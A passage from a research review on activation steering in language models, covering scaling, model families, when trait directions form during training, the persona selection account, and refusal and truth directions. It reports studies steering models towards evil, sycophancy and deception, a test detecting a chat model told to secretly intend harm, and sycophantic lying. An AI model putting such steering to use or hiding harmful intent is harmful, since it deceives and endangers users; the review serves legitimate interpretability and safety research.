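Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, examined how far such choices can distort a comparison. They studied 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. The main experiment covers 24 concepts, including cities, people, objects, animals and abstractions such as freedom. For each concept, they computed a vector as the difference between the model's mean activations on a few sentences about the concept and on ten neutral sentences. They then added this vector while the model processed neutral prompts and measured how the probabilities of certain words changed.

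The first test used raw vectors, a fixed coefficient and a fixed layer, and measured steering by the probability of the target word's first token. The effect grew with every increase in model size from Qwen3 0.6B to Qwen3 14B, but the models were steered at different relative strengths. The raw vector was anywhere from 12 to 27% as long as the residual stream, with no clear relation to model size, so the trend doesn't establish that larger models are easier to steer.

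The score was also a problem. A vector for Paris might make a model more likely to name any city, which would raise the probability of "Paris" without showing that the vector was specific to it. Wu and colleagues therefore measured the change in

log p(T) − log p(C)

where T is a set of target words (Paris, France, Eiffel, French) and C is a set of words for a paired concept, in this case Tokyo. A concept passed if its vector raised this difference, the vector for the paired concept lowered it, and random vectors did not raise it.

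Even with equal doses and a better score, the results depended on the layer and dose tested. As the dose increased, the effect rose, peaked and fell, and the peak came at different doses in different models. At a layer two-thirds of the way through the network and a dose of 1, the share of concepts that passed was 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25% in the five Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest. Someone who tested only this layer and dose might conclude that steering gets harder with size.

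They chose each model's layer and dose from 15 combinations. They picked the best combination using three-quarters of the concepts and scored it on the remaining quarter, then rotated the groups until every concept had been used for scoring. Picking and scoring on the same concepts would have favored combinations that did well by luck. The resulting pass rates were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%. Steering worked best about 80% of the way through every model, and a separate sweep of layers down to 90% of the depth also put the optimum near 80%.

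The average effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73. Size doubles about four and a half times between 0.6B and 14B, so the estimate implies a total rise of 1.4, with an upper limit of 3.3. The average effect in these models is 12. Wu and colleagues report no detectable trend but acknowledge that a moderate rise remains possible.

The interval is probably too narrow. It comes from resampling the concepts, which treats the five models as fixed, but the average effect varies widely between models (9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1). An ordinary regression through these five averages gives almost the same slope, 0.30, with an interval from about −3.7 to +4.3. The results therefore can't rule out a steep trend with size, in either direction, across models in general.

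Wu and colleagues also conclude that correcting any one of the three choices (units, score or operating point) removes the apparent growth. The evidence for this is weak, because when they corrected only the score and kept the raw units and the fixed layer, the slope was +0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62 that barely includes zero.

The search covered only six combinations of layer and dose for models with 24 billion parameters or more. Steering still had a statistically significant effect in all five of these models.

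| Family | Effect up to 14B (15 combinations) | Effect from 24B (6 combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 9.4; 1.7B: 17.2; 4B: 6.9; 8B: 13.2; 14B: 13.1 | 32B: 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | – | 72B: 7.1 |
| Llama 3 | 1B: 11.0; 3B: 13.1; 8B: 11.0 | 70B: 4.5 |
| Mistral | 8B: 7.0 | 24B: 5.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B: 21.0 | 27B: 22.9 |
| Phi | 3.8B: 29.4; 14B: 17.8 | – |

Four of the five large models have an effect of 7.1 or less, compared with two of the twelve smaller ones. This could be a real decline, but the search on the large models left out the weakest and strongest doses and may have missed the best operating point. The researchers also stored the large models' weights at lower precision to save memory. The lower precision is unlikely to explain the difference, because Qwen3 32B had similar effects (4.9 and 4.3) at two levels of precision.

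The audit shows that vectors can shift word predictions in a specific direction at every size tested. Its score ignores coherence, so it does not show that the large models have a usable window in which a vector could control what they write. In one example from Llama 3.1 8B, a Paris vector at a dose of 0.2 adds a Parisian street and a view of the Eiffel Tower to a short story. At 0.35, the model only repeats "Parisian" and "Paris France". All but one of the doses in the search were higher than 0.35.

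### From cities to character traits

None of the audit's 24 concepts is a behavioral trait, and the effect varied by type of concept. In Qwen3 8B, it averaged 20.4 for objects and 7.5 for abstractions. A trait such as sycophancy is arguably closer to the abstractions.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared 50 behaviors of different types in Llama 3.1 8B. They built steering vectors with the persona-vector procedure, added them at layer 15, and had GPT-4.1 score from 0 to 100 how strongly the answers showed each behavior. For comparison, they prompted Llama to adopt each behavior.

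| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak argue that a vector can change a model's manner but cannot supply the facts needed to imitate a particular person. If so, the Gemma 3 test may overstate how hard it is to steer traits in large models, because it measured whether steering could override a fact. The Pythia test may instead understate that difficulty, because it measured whether a vector could promote one word over another.

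The distinction between traits and facts is less certain than it looks in the table. Across all 50 behaviors, steering cut the coherence score from about 88 to 49, and the answers often drifted from the question. The ranking may also depend on steering strength. When Bas and Novak varied the strength, stock characters and matters of style reached the highest peak scores, while personality traits and misaligned behavior peaked lower and declined sooner as the strength increased. They tested one model at one layer, and they caution that larger models may respond differently.

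How much a trait can change also depends on how strongly the model already shows it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits in two models, with 8 billion and 20 billion parameters. Steering increased exaggerated or undesirable styles, such as being hyperbolic or impolite, the most and had little effect on traits the models show by default. If a larger model is more polite to begin with, a politeness vector will appear weaker in it.

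Researchers may be able to study how consistently a model represents a trait without first choosing a steering strength. Bas and Novak found no relationship between steering success and the size of the gap between positive and negative examples (r = −0.05). Braun found that success depends on whether the differences between individual pairs of examples point the same way, measured by their average cosine with the steering vector. Cosines ignore length, so researchers could compare this agreement across model sizes even if activations differ in scale.

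In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of model sizes on several traits. To generate examples of bad behavior for training safety classifiers, they steered OLMo 2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters towards sycophancy, hallucination, toxicity and answers that contradict a source text. They built the steering vectors in four ways and applied each at ten strengths. Their score combined the strength of the trait, the coherence of the text and the variety of its vocabulary.

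The 7B model did significantly better in 8 of the 16 combinations of trait and method, the 32B model did significantly better in 2, and the other 6 showed no clear difference. But Deshpande and colleagues used the same range of steering strengths for both models without scaling it to each model's activations. They also added a vector at every layer, so the deeper 32B model received more vectors. Because they compared the models over the whole range, the 32B model could have scored worse even if steering worked over an equally wide span of strengths in both models, but at different strengths in each.

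Choosing a layer separately for each model takes a lot of compute, so some researchers still skip this step. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) scales the layers chosen for the 7B model to get those for Qwen2.5-14B, and warns that this may have affected the results.

Steering worked better on the smaller models in tests of refusal in Llama 2 and of four traits in OLMo 2. This is weak evidence that traits get harder to steer with size, because neither test compared the models at the steering strength that worked best for each. A fair test would do that and count only coherent answers.

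### Differences between model families

Even a fair result from one model family may not hold in another. In the audit, four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters have effects ranging from 7.0 (Ministral) to 21.0 (Gemma 2). That threefold range is wider than the range across the Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B.

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) show how widely such differences occur. They tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods try to replace the worked examples in a prompt. For example, a model that sees several pairs of opposites and then a new word can usually give the new word's opposite. Researchers build a function vector from the outputs of attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) on such prompts, then add it when the model sees the new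 word alone. A task vector is the residual stream from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the model's own residual stream at one layer.

With default settings, function vectors reached at least 90% of five-shot accuracy in only 20% of model-task combinations. When Da Silva and colleagues searched for the best strength and the best number of attention heads, the figure rose to 52%. The default settings therefore caused much of the apparent failure, but almost half of the combinations still fell short. Task vectors reached the 90% threshold in 35% of combinations.

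The third method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more truthful by comparing the model's predictions at early and late layers. On one measure of truthfulness, it raised the score of the original LLaMA 7B from 0.41 to 0.52, left Llama 2 70B at 0.54, and lowered Qwen 2 72B from 0.63 to 0.46. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures, including their depth, width and vocabulary size, but found no pattern that explained which ones responded. Size mattered somewhat for task vectors, which worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. None of the three methods uses a vector for a behavioral trait, so these results show how much model families can vary, but not whether large models are harder to steer towards a trait.

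Model families can also fail in different ways. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), which tests writing styles, Qwen more often became incoherent when steered, while Llama more often failed to produce the style. Such differences remain even when the vectors have the same length, as in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), which compares function vectors with other vectors. In Llama, the vector for the intended task had a normalized effect of 0.82, and none of the four comparison vectors exceeded 0.09. In Qwen, the intended vector had an effect of 0.54, while three control vectors reached 0.61 to 0.67.

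Gemma differs from the other model families in another comparison. In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) built directions for refusal, sycophancy, toxicity and seven other properties in chat models from five families. Directions from models of different widths can't be compared directly, so they described each direction by its cosines with the model's activations on the same 300 prompts. Directions for the same property had an average similarity of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but only 0.19 between those four and Gemma.

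Kim and Han tested Gemma 2, while the LessWrong test used Gemma 3, so the later models may not share this peculiarity. The two Gemma 2 models also have some of the largest effects in the audit, so the peculiarity does not make Gemma hard to steer in general. But it is a reason to repeat the false-answer test on several sizes of Llama or Qwen before treating the shrinking window as an effect of size.

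## Do trait directions come from pre-training or from post-training?

Comparing checkpoints from a single training run avoids the differences between model families, because the architecture stays fixed. It can also show which stage of training creates a trait direction. If pre-training creates the direction for sycophancy and post-training leaves it in place, a developer could find it once in a base model and use it on every chat model built from that base. If post-training creates the direction, the developer would have to search for it in each new chat model.

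Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. The developers of OLMo-3-7B released a checkpoint for about every 4 billion tokens of pre-training. The researchers chose 17 of these, from 4.2 billion tokens to the end of pre-training at about 6.1 trillion. Eleven come from the first 4% of the run, when they expected the directions to form.

### Four traits in one training run

The study covers four traits: evil (harming or manipulating people out of malice), sycophantic, impolite and humorous. Each prompt described a fictional character named Alex and began a sentence, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". Five phrasings of the description and 20 openings gave 100 prompts per trait. The researchers tested steering on 20 new openings without a description, comparing the model's continuations with and without steering.

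They also kept the dose the same across checkpoints, which matters because the typical length of an activation changes a lot early in training. For OLMo's base checkpoints, the dose was 0.3 for humor and 0.5 for the other traits. Several of the size comparisons in the previous section lacked this control.

The earliest checkpoints produced text that was incoherent or did not show the trait, so the researchers could not build vectors from them. The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pre-training, which is about 13 billion tokens, or roughly 100,000 novels. The directions may have formed earlier, since the method can only find them once the model produces passable text.

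The effects were already strong at 21 billion tokens. The unsteered model continued the opening "If Alex had to deal with competitors in business" by writing that Alex would produce things nobody else could. With the evil vector, it wrote that "the only way to get rid of them is to kill them". The judge scored this answer 89.5 out of 100 for evil and 61.6 for coherence.

Traits became steerable at different points in pre-training. Evil reached its full steering effect almost immediately, while humor was still barely steerable at the end. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that malice is common and simple in online text, while humor takes skills the base model is still learning. How often a checkpoint could express a trait on request did not predict how well its vector worked. Some checkpoints that rarely expressed the trait gave vectors as effective as those from later checkpoints.

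### Several directions for one trait

The early vectors also worked on the final chat model, even though they pointed in quite different directions from the later ones. A trait's vector from the earliest usable checkpoint had a cosine of about 0.3 with its vector from the end of pre-training. The two are still clearly related, since 0.3 is well above the 0.016 typical of random directions at a width of 4,096.

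With a cosine similarity of 0.3 between the early and final vectors, a dose of 0.5 along the early vector moves the activation by only 0.15 along the final one. Either this small shift is enough to bring out the trait, or the rest of the early vector also promotes it. Vectors from later checkpoints generally had larger effects on the chat model.

Another experiment suggests that one trait can have several effective directions. The researchers built three vectors for evil from the finished base model, one each from character descriptions, short dialogues and stories. Every pair of vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.5, yet each vector also raised the evil score on the other two kinds of text, and all but one of these increases were statistically significant. On dialogues, the story vector raised the score by 25.5 points, more than the dialogue vector's 18.8.

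Steering with the three vectors also produced somewhat different kinds of evil. The description vector led to more attacks on people who had challenged the character, while the dialogue vector led to more harm justified by moral views and very little sadism. The kind of evil captured by the evil vector also changed during pre-training, as sadism became more common in the text used to build it.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that "the same direction persists across all alignment stages", which is too strong a claim for the early vectors. Their results show that a direction that promotes evil exists early and still works after post-training, but they do not show that the final direction exists early. The cosine comparisons also stop at the end of pre-training, so they do not measure how far post-training moved the vectors.

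### What SFT, DPO and RLVR changed

To see what each stage of post-training did, the researchers applied the base-model vectors to the model after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR, and measured how many points steering added to the trait score. A smaller increase means that the same steering affects the model less, not that the model shows the trait less in ordinary use.

SFT reduced the effect only for impoliteness, perhaps because its example answers are polite, and increased it for evil, sycophancy and humor. DPO then reduced the effects for evil and sycophancy, and RLVR reduced them slightly more. The researchers link the drop after DPO to training pairs that favored harmless answers. If they are right, the training data may matter more than the training method.

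The rise after SFT is harder to interpret. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suspect that trait vectors are easier to extract from a model that follows instructions. That could explain the rise they found with a new vector built from the SFT model, but not the rise in evil they found when every vector came from the base model. The change of prompt is a more likely cause, because the base model continued sentences about Alex while the SFT model answered questions in a chat format. All three post-trained models used the chat format, so the drop between SFT and DPO is more trustworthy than the rise before it.

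### A second model, with an exception

Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model with different training data, gave broadly similar results. Trait vectors already worked at its first public checkpoint, 210 billion tokens (1.4%) into pre-training. They changed less after that than OLMo's did, which is expected because the Apertus measurements start later.

Evil is an exception. Vectors for evil taken before the first 13 trillion of 15 trillion pre-training tokens had almost no effect on the Apertus chat model. Vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy taken during pre-training mostly still worked on it.

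The researchers also retuned the doses for the chat model, raising them from 0.2 to 0.5 for sycophancy and from 0.15 to 0.7 for impoliteness. This is reasonable for testing whether a vector works at all, but it means the effects in the base and chat models are not directly comparable.

Both models are small, and four traits are too few to represent behavior in general. The evidence also depends on language models that judge text. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge hardly changed the vectors (the two versions for each trait had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93), but it changed the measured effects. For dialogues steered with the dialogue vector, one judge gave an average evil score of about 20 and the other gave 48. A high score for a base model also means only that it wrote about a cruel Alex, not that the model itself acts cruelly.

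### The persona selection account

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for why a base model, which has never been an assistant, would have directions for sycophancy or malice. Pre-training text is full of people and fictional characters, and predicting what they say next requires some model of their beliefs, goals and temperaments. A base model therefore learns to simulate many characters. Post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chat model behaves.

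The account predicts that trait directions exist before post-training and that the Assistant uses the same directions as other characters. The tracing study supports the first prediction well. As evidence for the second, Marks and colleagues cite a study by Miles Wang and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o on narrow examples of bad behavior and found that it became broadly misaligned. One internal feature controlled much of this misalignment and was also active on quotes from morally questionable characters in pre-training text.

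Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested the prediction that if the Assistant is a character the base model already knows, the base model should recognize subtle signs of that character's intentions. Amram told the chat version of OLMo 3 7B that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to do so and should act helpfully. Its answers to everyday dilemmas looked normal, and filters removed any that did not.

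Amram then gave each answer to the base model twice, once after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and once after a neutral description, and compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the text:

Λ = log P(answer | harmful description) − log P(answer | neutral description)

This score, summed over 30 answers, separated the secretly harmful model from an ordinary one with an AUROC of 0.94. When asked directly which model had written the answers, GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 and the chat model that wrote them scored 0.36. Qwen 2.5 7B, a base model from a different family, did nearly as well as OLMo's own base model. But the method failed when the models wrote number sequences instead of advice, scoring 0.52 at distinguishing secret harm from secret friendship. The score is also based on probabilities of text, so it shows that the base model has the relevant knowledge but not that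 the model stores this knowledge along a direction.

A chat model could reuse trait directions from pre-training even if its behavior is not well described as that of a single character. To test the stronger claim that it is, researchers need to know where the Assistant lies among the other characters a model can play.

### The Assistant among 275 roles

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped these characters in the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They built the axis as follows:

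1. They drew up 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, with five system prompts for each role and 240 questions for all of them.
2. The model answered every question under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. It also answered the questions 1,200 times as itself.
3. They filtered and averaged the answers much as in the persona-vector procedure, which gave a vector for each role.
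4. They subtracted the average vector of the fully played roles from the average activation of the default Assistant. The result is the Assistant Axis.

This direction is the difference between the mean for the Assistant and the mean for all the other characters. It resembles the direction along which the roles vary most, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Analysts and reviewers lie near the Assistant's end of that second direction, while bards and ghosts lie near the other end. The roles fall in a very similar order in all three models.

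Steering a model along the axis changes its behavior. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from. It said it was a language model built in China, but when they steered it away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. They also kept chat models in the Assistant character by limiting how far activations could drift along the axis.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis exists before post-training. They ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on role-play answers written by the chat version and repeated the analysis. The main directions of variation were nearly identical to the chat version's. They then added the chat models' axis to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". With steering towards the Assistant, the completions described more therapists and consultants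 and fewer people with a religious purpose. Words such as "friendly" and "helpful" also appeared more often after "I would describe myself as".

Lu and colleagues infer that the axis starts out as a direction for helpful humans and becomes associated with AI during post-training. The steering results, which come from models four to ten times larger than those in the tracing study, support this. However, both tests rely on either the chat model's text or its axis. They show that the base models respond sensibly to the direction, but not that researchers would have found the same axis using only text the base models wrote.

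### Emotions before and after post-training

Emotions allow a comparison across more models. The account's prediction also applies to them, though they are not quite behavioral traits, because a model can represent a sad character without sounding sad itself. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotion probes reach the same AUROC in base and chat models, although post-training rearranges the underlying geometry.

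*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) measured the geometry of 21 emotions in six pairs of base and chat models. The models read short passages about people feeling each emotion. Jeong averaged the final activations for each emotion, subtracted the average over all 21, and computed the cosine between every pair of emotions. The table gives the rank correlation between the 210 cosines in each base model and those in its chat counterpart.

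| Model | Base–chat correlation |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.985 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.975 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.950 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.922 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.918 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.190 |

Post-training barely changed which emotions have similar representations in five families, but in Gemma 3 1B it seems to have changed almost everything. The layer that best separates the emotions moved from layer 9 to layer 15 of 26. Steering produced empty or repetitive text before post-training and coherent emotional text at low strengths afterward. Jeong suggests that post-training reorganizes emotion representations only when pre-training has left them immature.

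That explanation rests on one model whose measurements may be unreliable. In the Gemma base model, activations for unrelated sentences point in almost the same direction (their average cosine is 0.997), so differences between emotions can only be small. Its correlations with all the other models are also about 0.2. The low score may therefore reflect noise in the base model rather than a change in its geometry, though noise would not explain why steering improved.

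Even a correlation near 1 doesn't guarantee that a vector from the base model would work in the chat model, because rotating all 21 directions together would leave every cosine between them unchanged. The tracing study tested this transfer directly. Jeong's main results also come from models reading about emotions. In two chat models, directions taken from text the models wrote themselves were arranged rather differently, with correlations between the two methods of only 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B.

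In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) also compared training stages in a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used stories to build vectors for 171 emotion words, then used the same vectors to read the base and post-trained models just before the Assistant's reply. The two models' readings correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones, such as a prompt from a user who has cut off friends and family to talk to the AI.

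Post-training raised the readings for subdued emotions such as brooding and gloomy, and lowered them for playful, exuberant and spiteful. The changes were nearly the same for both kinds of prompt (r = 0.90). The model's answers changed to match. When told it was basically perfect, the base model said it was flattered, while the post-trained model said such praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

The account would predict this if post-training gave the Assistant a calmer temperament using emotions the model already represented. But Sofroniew and colleagues assumed that the vectors keep their meaning through post-training and did not measure whether the directions moved. The study shows a change in how active the directions are, but the directions may also have changed.

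### Results that fit less well

Moskvoretskii and colleagues say that post-training only tunes a persona's volume, but the size of the change seems to differ between personas. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) tested whether a single multiplier could describe how post-training changes the effects of 57 persona attributes, using seven pairs of models from before and after a stage of training. In six pairs, separate multipliers predicted the answers to new questions better than a shared one, although the evidence is firm mainly for OLMo-3. The tracing study's own results also differ by trait, since SFT weakened impoliteness and strengthened the other three traits.

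Post-training also creates some new features. Marks and colleagues cite a study by Minder and colleagues in which under 1% of features were specific to the chat model. These features often concern refusal, false information or questions about the model's emotions. Refusal fits the account less well than the four traits do. Even so few features could matter a great deal for safety. Marks and colleagues add that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case current methods would exaggerate how much chat models inherit from pre-training.

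Some behavior also appears outside the Assistant's own replies. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a probability puzzle and a program for poisoning a city's water. The model wrote that the coin landed on the side for the puzzle in 88% of cases and on the other side in 1%. Across 50 versions of this test, the base model usually gave both sides about equal probability. A model that only simulated characters would have no reason to favor one side in the user's message. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's preferences influence everything the model writes or the model has acquired preferences that belong to no character.

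In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) raise a different difficulty for the view that the Assistant is one character among many, which implies that it should have much in common with characters in stories. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the features of Gemma 3 4B's chat version when it answered as itself, played a role such as a teacher or a dog, and wrote a story. At an early, a middle and a late layer, the Assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the roles but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories. At the later layers, features that make the model behave like the Assistant were still active when it played roles, but not when it wrote stories.

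A role in this chat model therefore looks more like the Assistant playing a part than like an independent character. This also matters for the Assistant Axis, which treats role-play answers as examples of other characters. However, the counts probably understate how much the Assistant shares with story characters, because Danilov and colleagues first discarded features that were about equally common in all the settings. They also did not test the base model, so the Assistant's features could come from either pre-training or post-training.

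## Which trait directions does post-training move?

To measure how far post-training moves a trait direction, researchers find the direction for the same trait in a base model and in its chat version, then compute the cosine between the two. The directions are comparable because the chat model starts from the base model's weights, so the two models share a coordinate system. Researchers can also run a transfer test, using one model's direction to read or steer the other. Vectors from a base model often still work after post-training, but this does not show how far the direction moved.

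### Truth stays in place

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, applied both checks to truth and refusal, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared each base model with its developer's chat version and with a version that other researchers had trained from the same base using only SFT.

Du and colleagues computed the truth direction as the difference between the mean activations on true and false statements, taken at the last token in layer 12 of Llama and layer 13 of Mistral. The directions from the three versions of Llama had high cosine similarity. To test reading, they trained probes on five sets of statements, such as those about inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on a sixth. On Llama's chat version, the base model's probe was between 2.3 points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than the chat version's own probe. The results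 for Mistral were similar.

To test steering, they showed the model four labeled examples and a new statement, then tried to flip its answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE". For false statements, they measured

effect = (D′ − D) / (1 − D)

where D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" before steering, and D′ is the same difference afterward. If steering moves D from −0.8 to 0.7, the effect is 1.5/1.8 = 0.83, and a complete flip would score 1. In Llama's chat version, the base model's direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90 across the six sets, and the chat version's own direction scored between 0.62 and 0.88.

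A developer could therefore find this direction once and reuse it. But the tests cover only short factual statements, and a model that can detect false statements may still generate them.

### Refusal transfers better one way

Du and colleagues computed each model's refusal direction as the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, using the layer and token position that worked best in that model. In Llama, the base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with those of the SFT and chat versions. They then added each direction to a model's activations while it answered harmless requests, and counted the answers that began with a phrase such as "I can't".

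| Steered model | Refusals without steering | With its own direction | With the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1% | 59% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 2% | 75% | 9% |

The base directions had little effect on the Llama and Gemma chat models. They had more effect on the SFT version of Llama, which Du and colleagues tentatively attribute to that version's stronger tendency to refuse. The SFT version's direction raised refusals in the chat version to 98%, even though different developers had post-trained the two. Separate post-training runs on the same base model can therefore produce refusal directions that work in each other's models.

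*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence for transfer from chat to base models. It covers the same Qwen and Gemma pairs and an older model, LLaMA 1 7B. The three base models already refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Adding a refusal direction from either the base or the chat model raised the refusal rate above 88% in the Qwen and Gemma base models, and also made them refuse harmless requests.

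The directions transferred less well in LLaMA 1. Its base model's vector often produced what Kissane and colleagues call incompetent refusals, where the model says it doesn't understand or know how to help. LLaMA 1's training data predates ChatGPT, while the newer base models may have learned refusals from chatbot text online. Some of what looks like a direction from pre-training may therefore come from other models' post-training.

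One possible explanation for the asymmetry is that base models can already refuse, but harmful requests don't strongly trigger refusal. Suppose that one coordinate of the residual stream tracks how harmful a request is, and a second triggers a refusal once it reaches 5. The refusal vector is the average for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. In this example, it is (4, 1) in the base model, which seldom refuses harmful requests, and (4, 8) in the chat model, which usually does.

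Adding the chat model's vector to a harmless request at (0, 0) makes both models refuse, while adding the base model's vector makes neither refuse. The vectors have a cosine of only 0.65, although both coordinates mean the same thing in both models and the only change from post-training is a stronger link between harm and refusal.

The asymmetry may be smaller than these two studies suggest, because the researchers set the steering strength differently. Kissane and colleagues tuned it, while Du and colleagues added the difference in means without rescaling it. Without rescaling, a base model's vector may be too short to work in a chat model. In the example, multiplying the base vector by five would reach the threshold, but it would also push the harm coordinate to 20, which could make the text incoherent. The base vectors may also be poor estimates, since the one for Llama produced refusals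 only 59% of the time in the model it came from.

### A probe can survive a rotation

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) shows that a probe can remain useful after the direction it was trained to read has moved. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models built from the same base. One was the developer's chat version, and the other was a distilled reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by training the base on reasoning text from a stronger model.

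The probes were trained on prompts from XSTest, which pairs harmful requests with safe ones that use the same alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, while the same question about a person is not. The difference in means between unsafe and safe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts not used for training, AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

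A probe scores an activation by its component along the probe's weights w, so movement perpendicular to w leaves the score unchanged. If the difference between the two groups starts out parallel to w and rotates by an angle θ, its component along w shrinks to cos θ of its former size. At 30 degrees, 87% remains. When the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width,

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

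where d is the distance between the group averages in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. An AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to d = 2.09. Reducing d to 87% of that gives 1.81, and the AUROC falls only to 0.90.

In the distilled models, the old probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, slightly more than the 82 to 86% predicted from the angles. The estimates are noisy, but the gap would make sense if part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights. The weights of a probe fitted by logistic regression need not point along the difference in means, so that difference can rotate without changing its component along the weights.

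Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety. Tsatsos built 38 comparison directions from labels such as whether a prompt began with "How", and most of them rotated about as much as the safety direction.

Both this study and the one by Du and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with its chat version, but they got very different results. Tsatsos measured a rotation of 24 degrees (a cosine of 0.91), while Du and colleagues found a very low cosine. Both subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. But Tsatsos gave the two models identical text and averaged over the last eight tokens. Du and colleagues used a different template for each model, and read the base model at the fourth-to-last token and the chat model at the last.

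Just before it answers, a chat model's activations may reflect its decision to refuse as well as the harmfulness of the request. The two studies also used different prompts and scaled the activations differently, so they don't isolate the cause. Still, the low cosine for refusal is weak evidence that post-training moved an existing direction, because the base and chat vectors may describe different things.

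### Sycophantic lying moves away from other lies

Truth directions learned from simple facts do not work for every kind of lie. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) collected true and false statements of five kinds (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and built two tests of lying.

For sycophantic lying, a model first answered science and mathematics questions, which established what it believed. It then answered the same questions after a user claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and gave an answer. A response counted as a sycophantic lie if the model dropped its original answer to agree with the user. In the matching honest case, the user favored the answer the model had already given.

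In the other test, called expectation-inverted lying, the prompt instructed the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as a lie.

In the chat model Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of the five ordinary kinds of truth worked well on the others. But these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the two tests of lying. A probe trained on all the data did well on everything, so a general truth direction exists, though training on one kind of statement may not find it.

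Ying and colleagues also found that probes trained on ordinary truth detected sycophantic lies less well in chat models than in base models. The AUROC was 0.74 in both the 70B and 8B Llama base models, but 0.62 in the 70B chat model and 0.59 in the 8B chat model. Two Qwen models showed a similar decline, but only when the researchers trained the probes with a stronger penalty on large weights.

The chat model still represents sycophantic lying clearly. In the 70B chat model, a probe trained on sycophantic lies detected other examples with an AUROC above 0.95. Post-training made the direction for sycophantic lies more separate from the one for ordinary falsehoods; the two were partly aligned in the base model.

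Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. They did not test whether the separation causes sycophancy, and the 70B chat model gave in to the user in only 8.5% of cases. The separation could equally result from learning to agree with users.

### A general truth direction reads well but steers poorly

Ying and colleagues also separated general truth directions from specific ones. They trained a probe on all kinds of truth together, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. They then trained a separate probe for each kind on the remaining activations. Each resulting direction distinguished true from false within its own kind but performed close to chance on the others.

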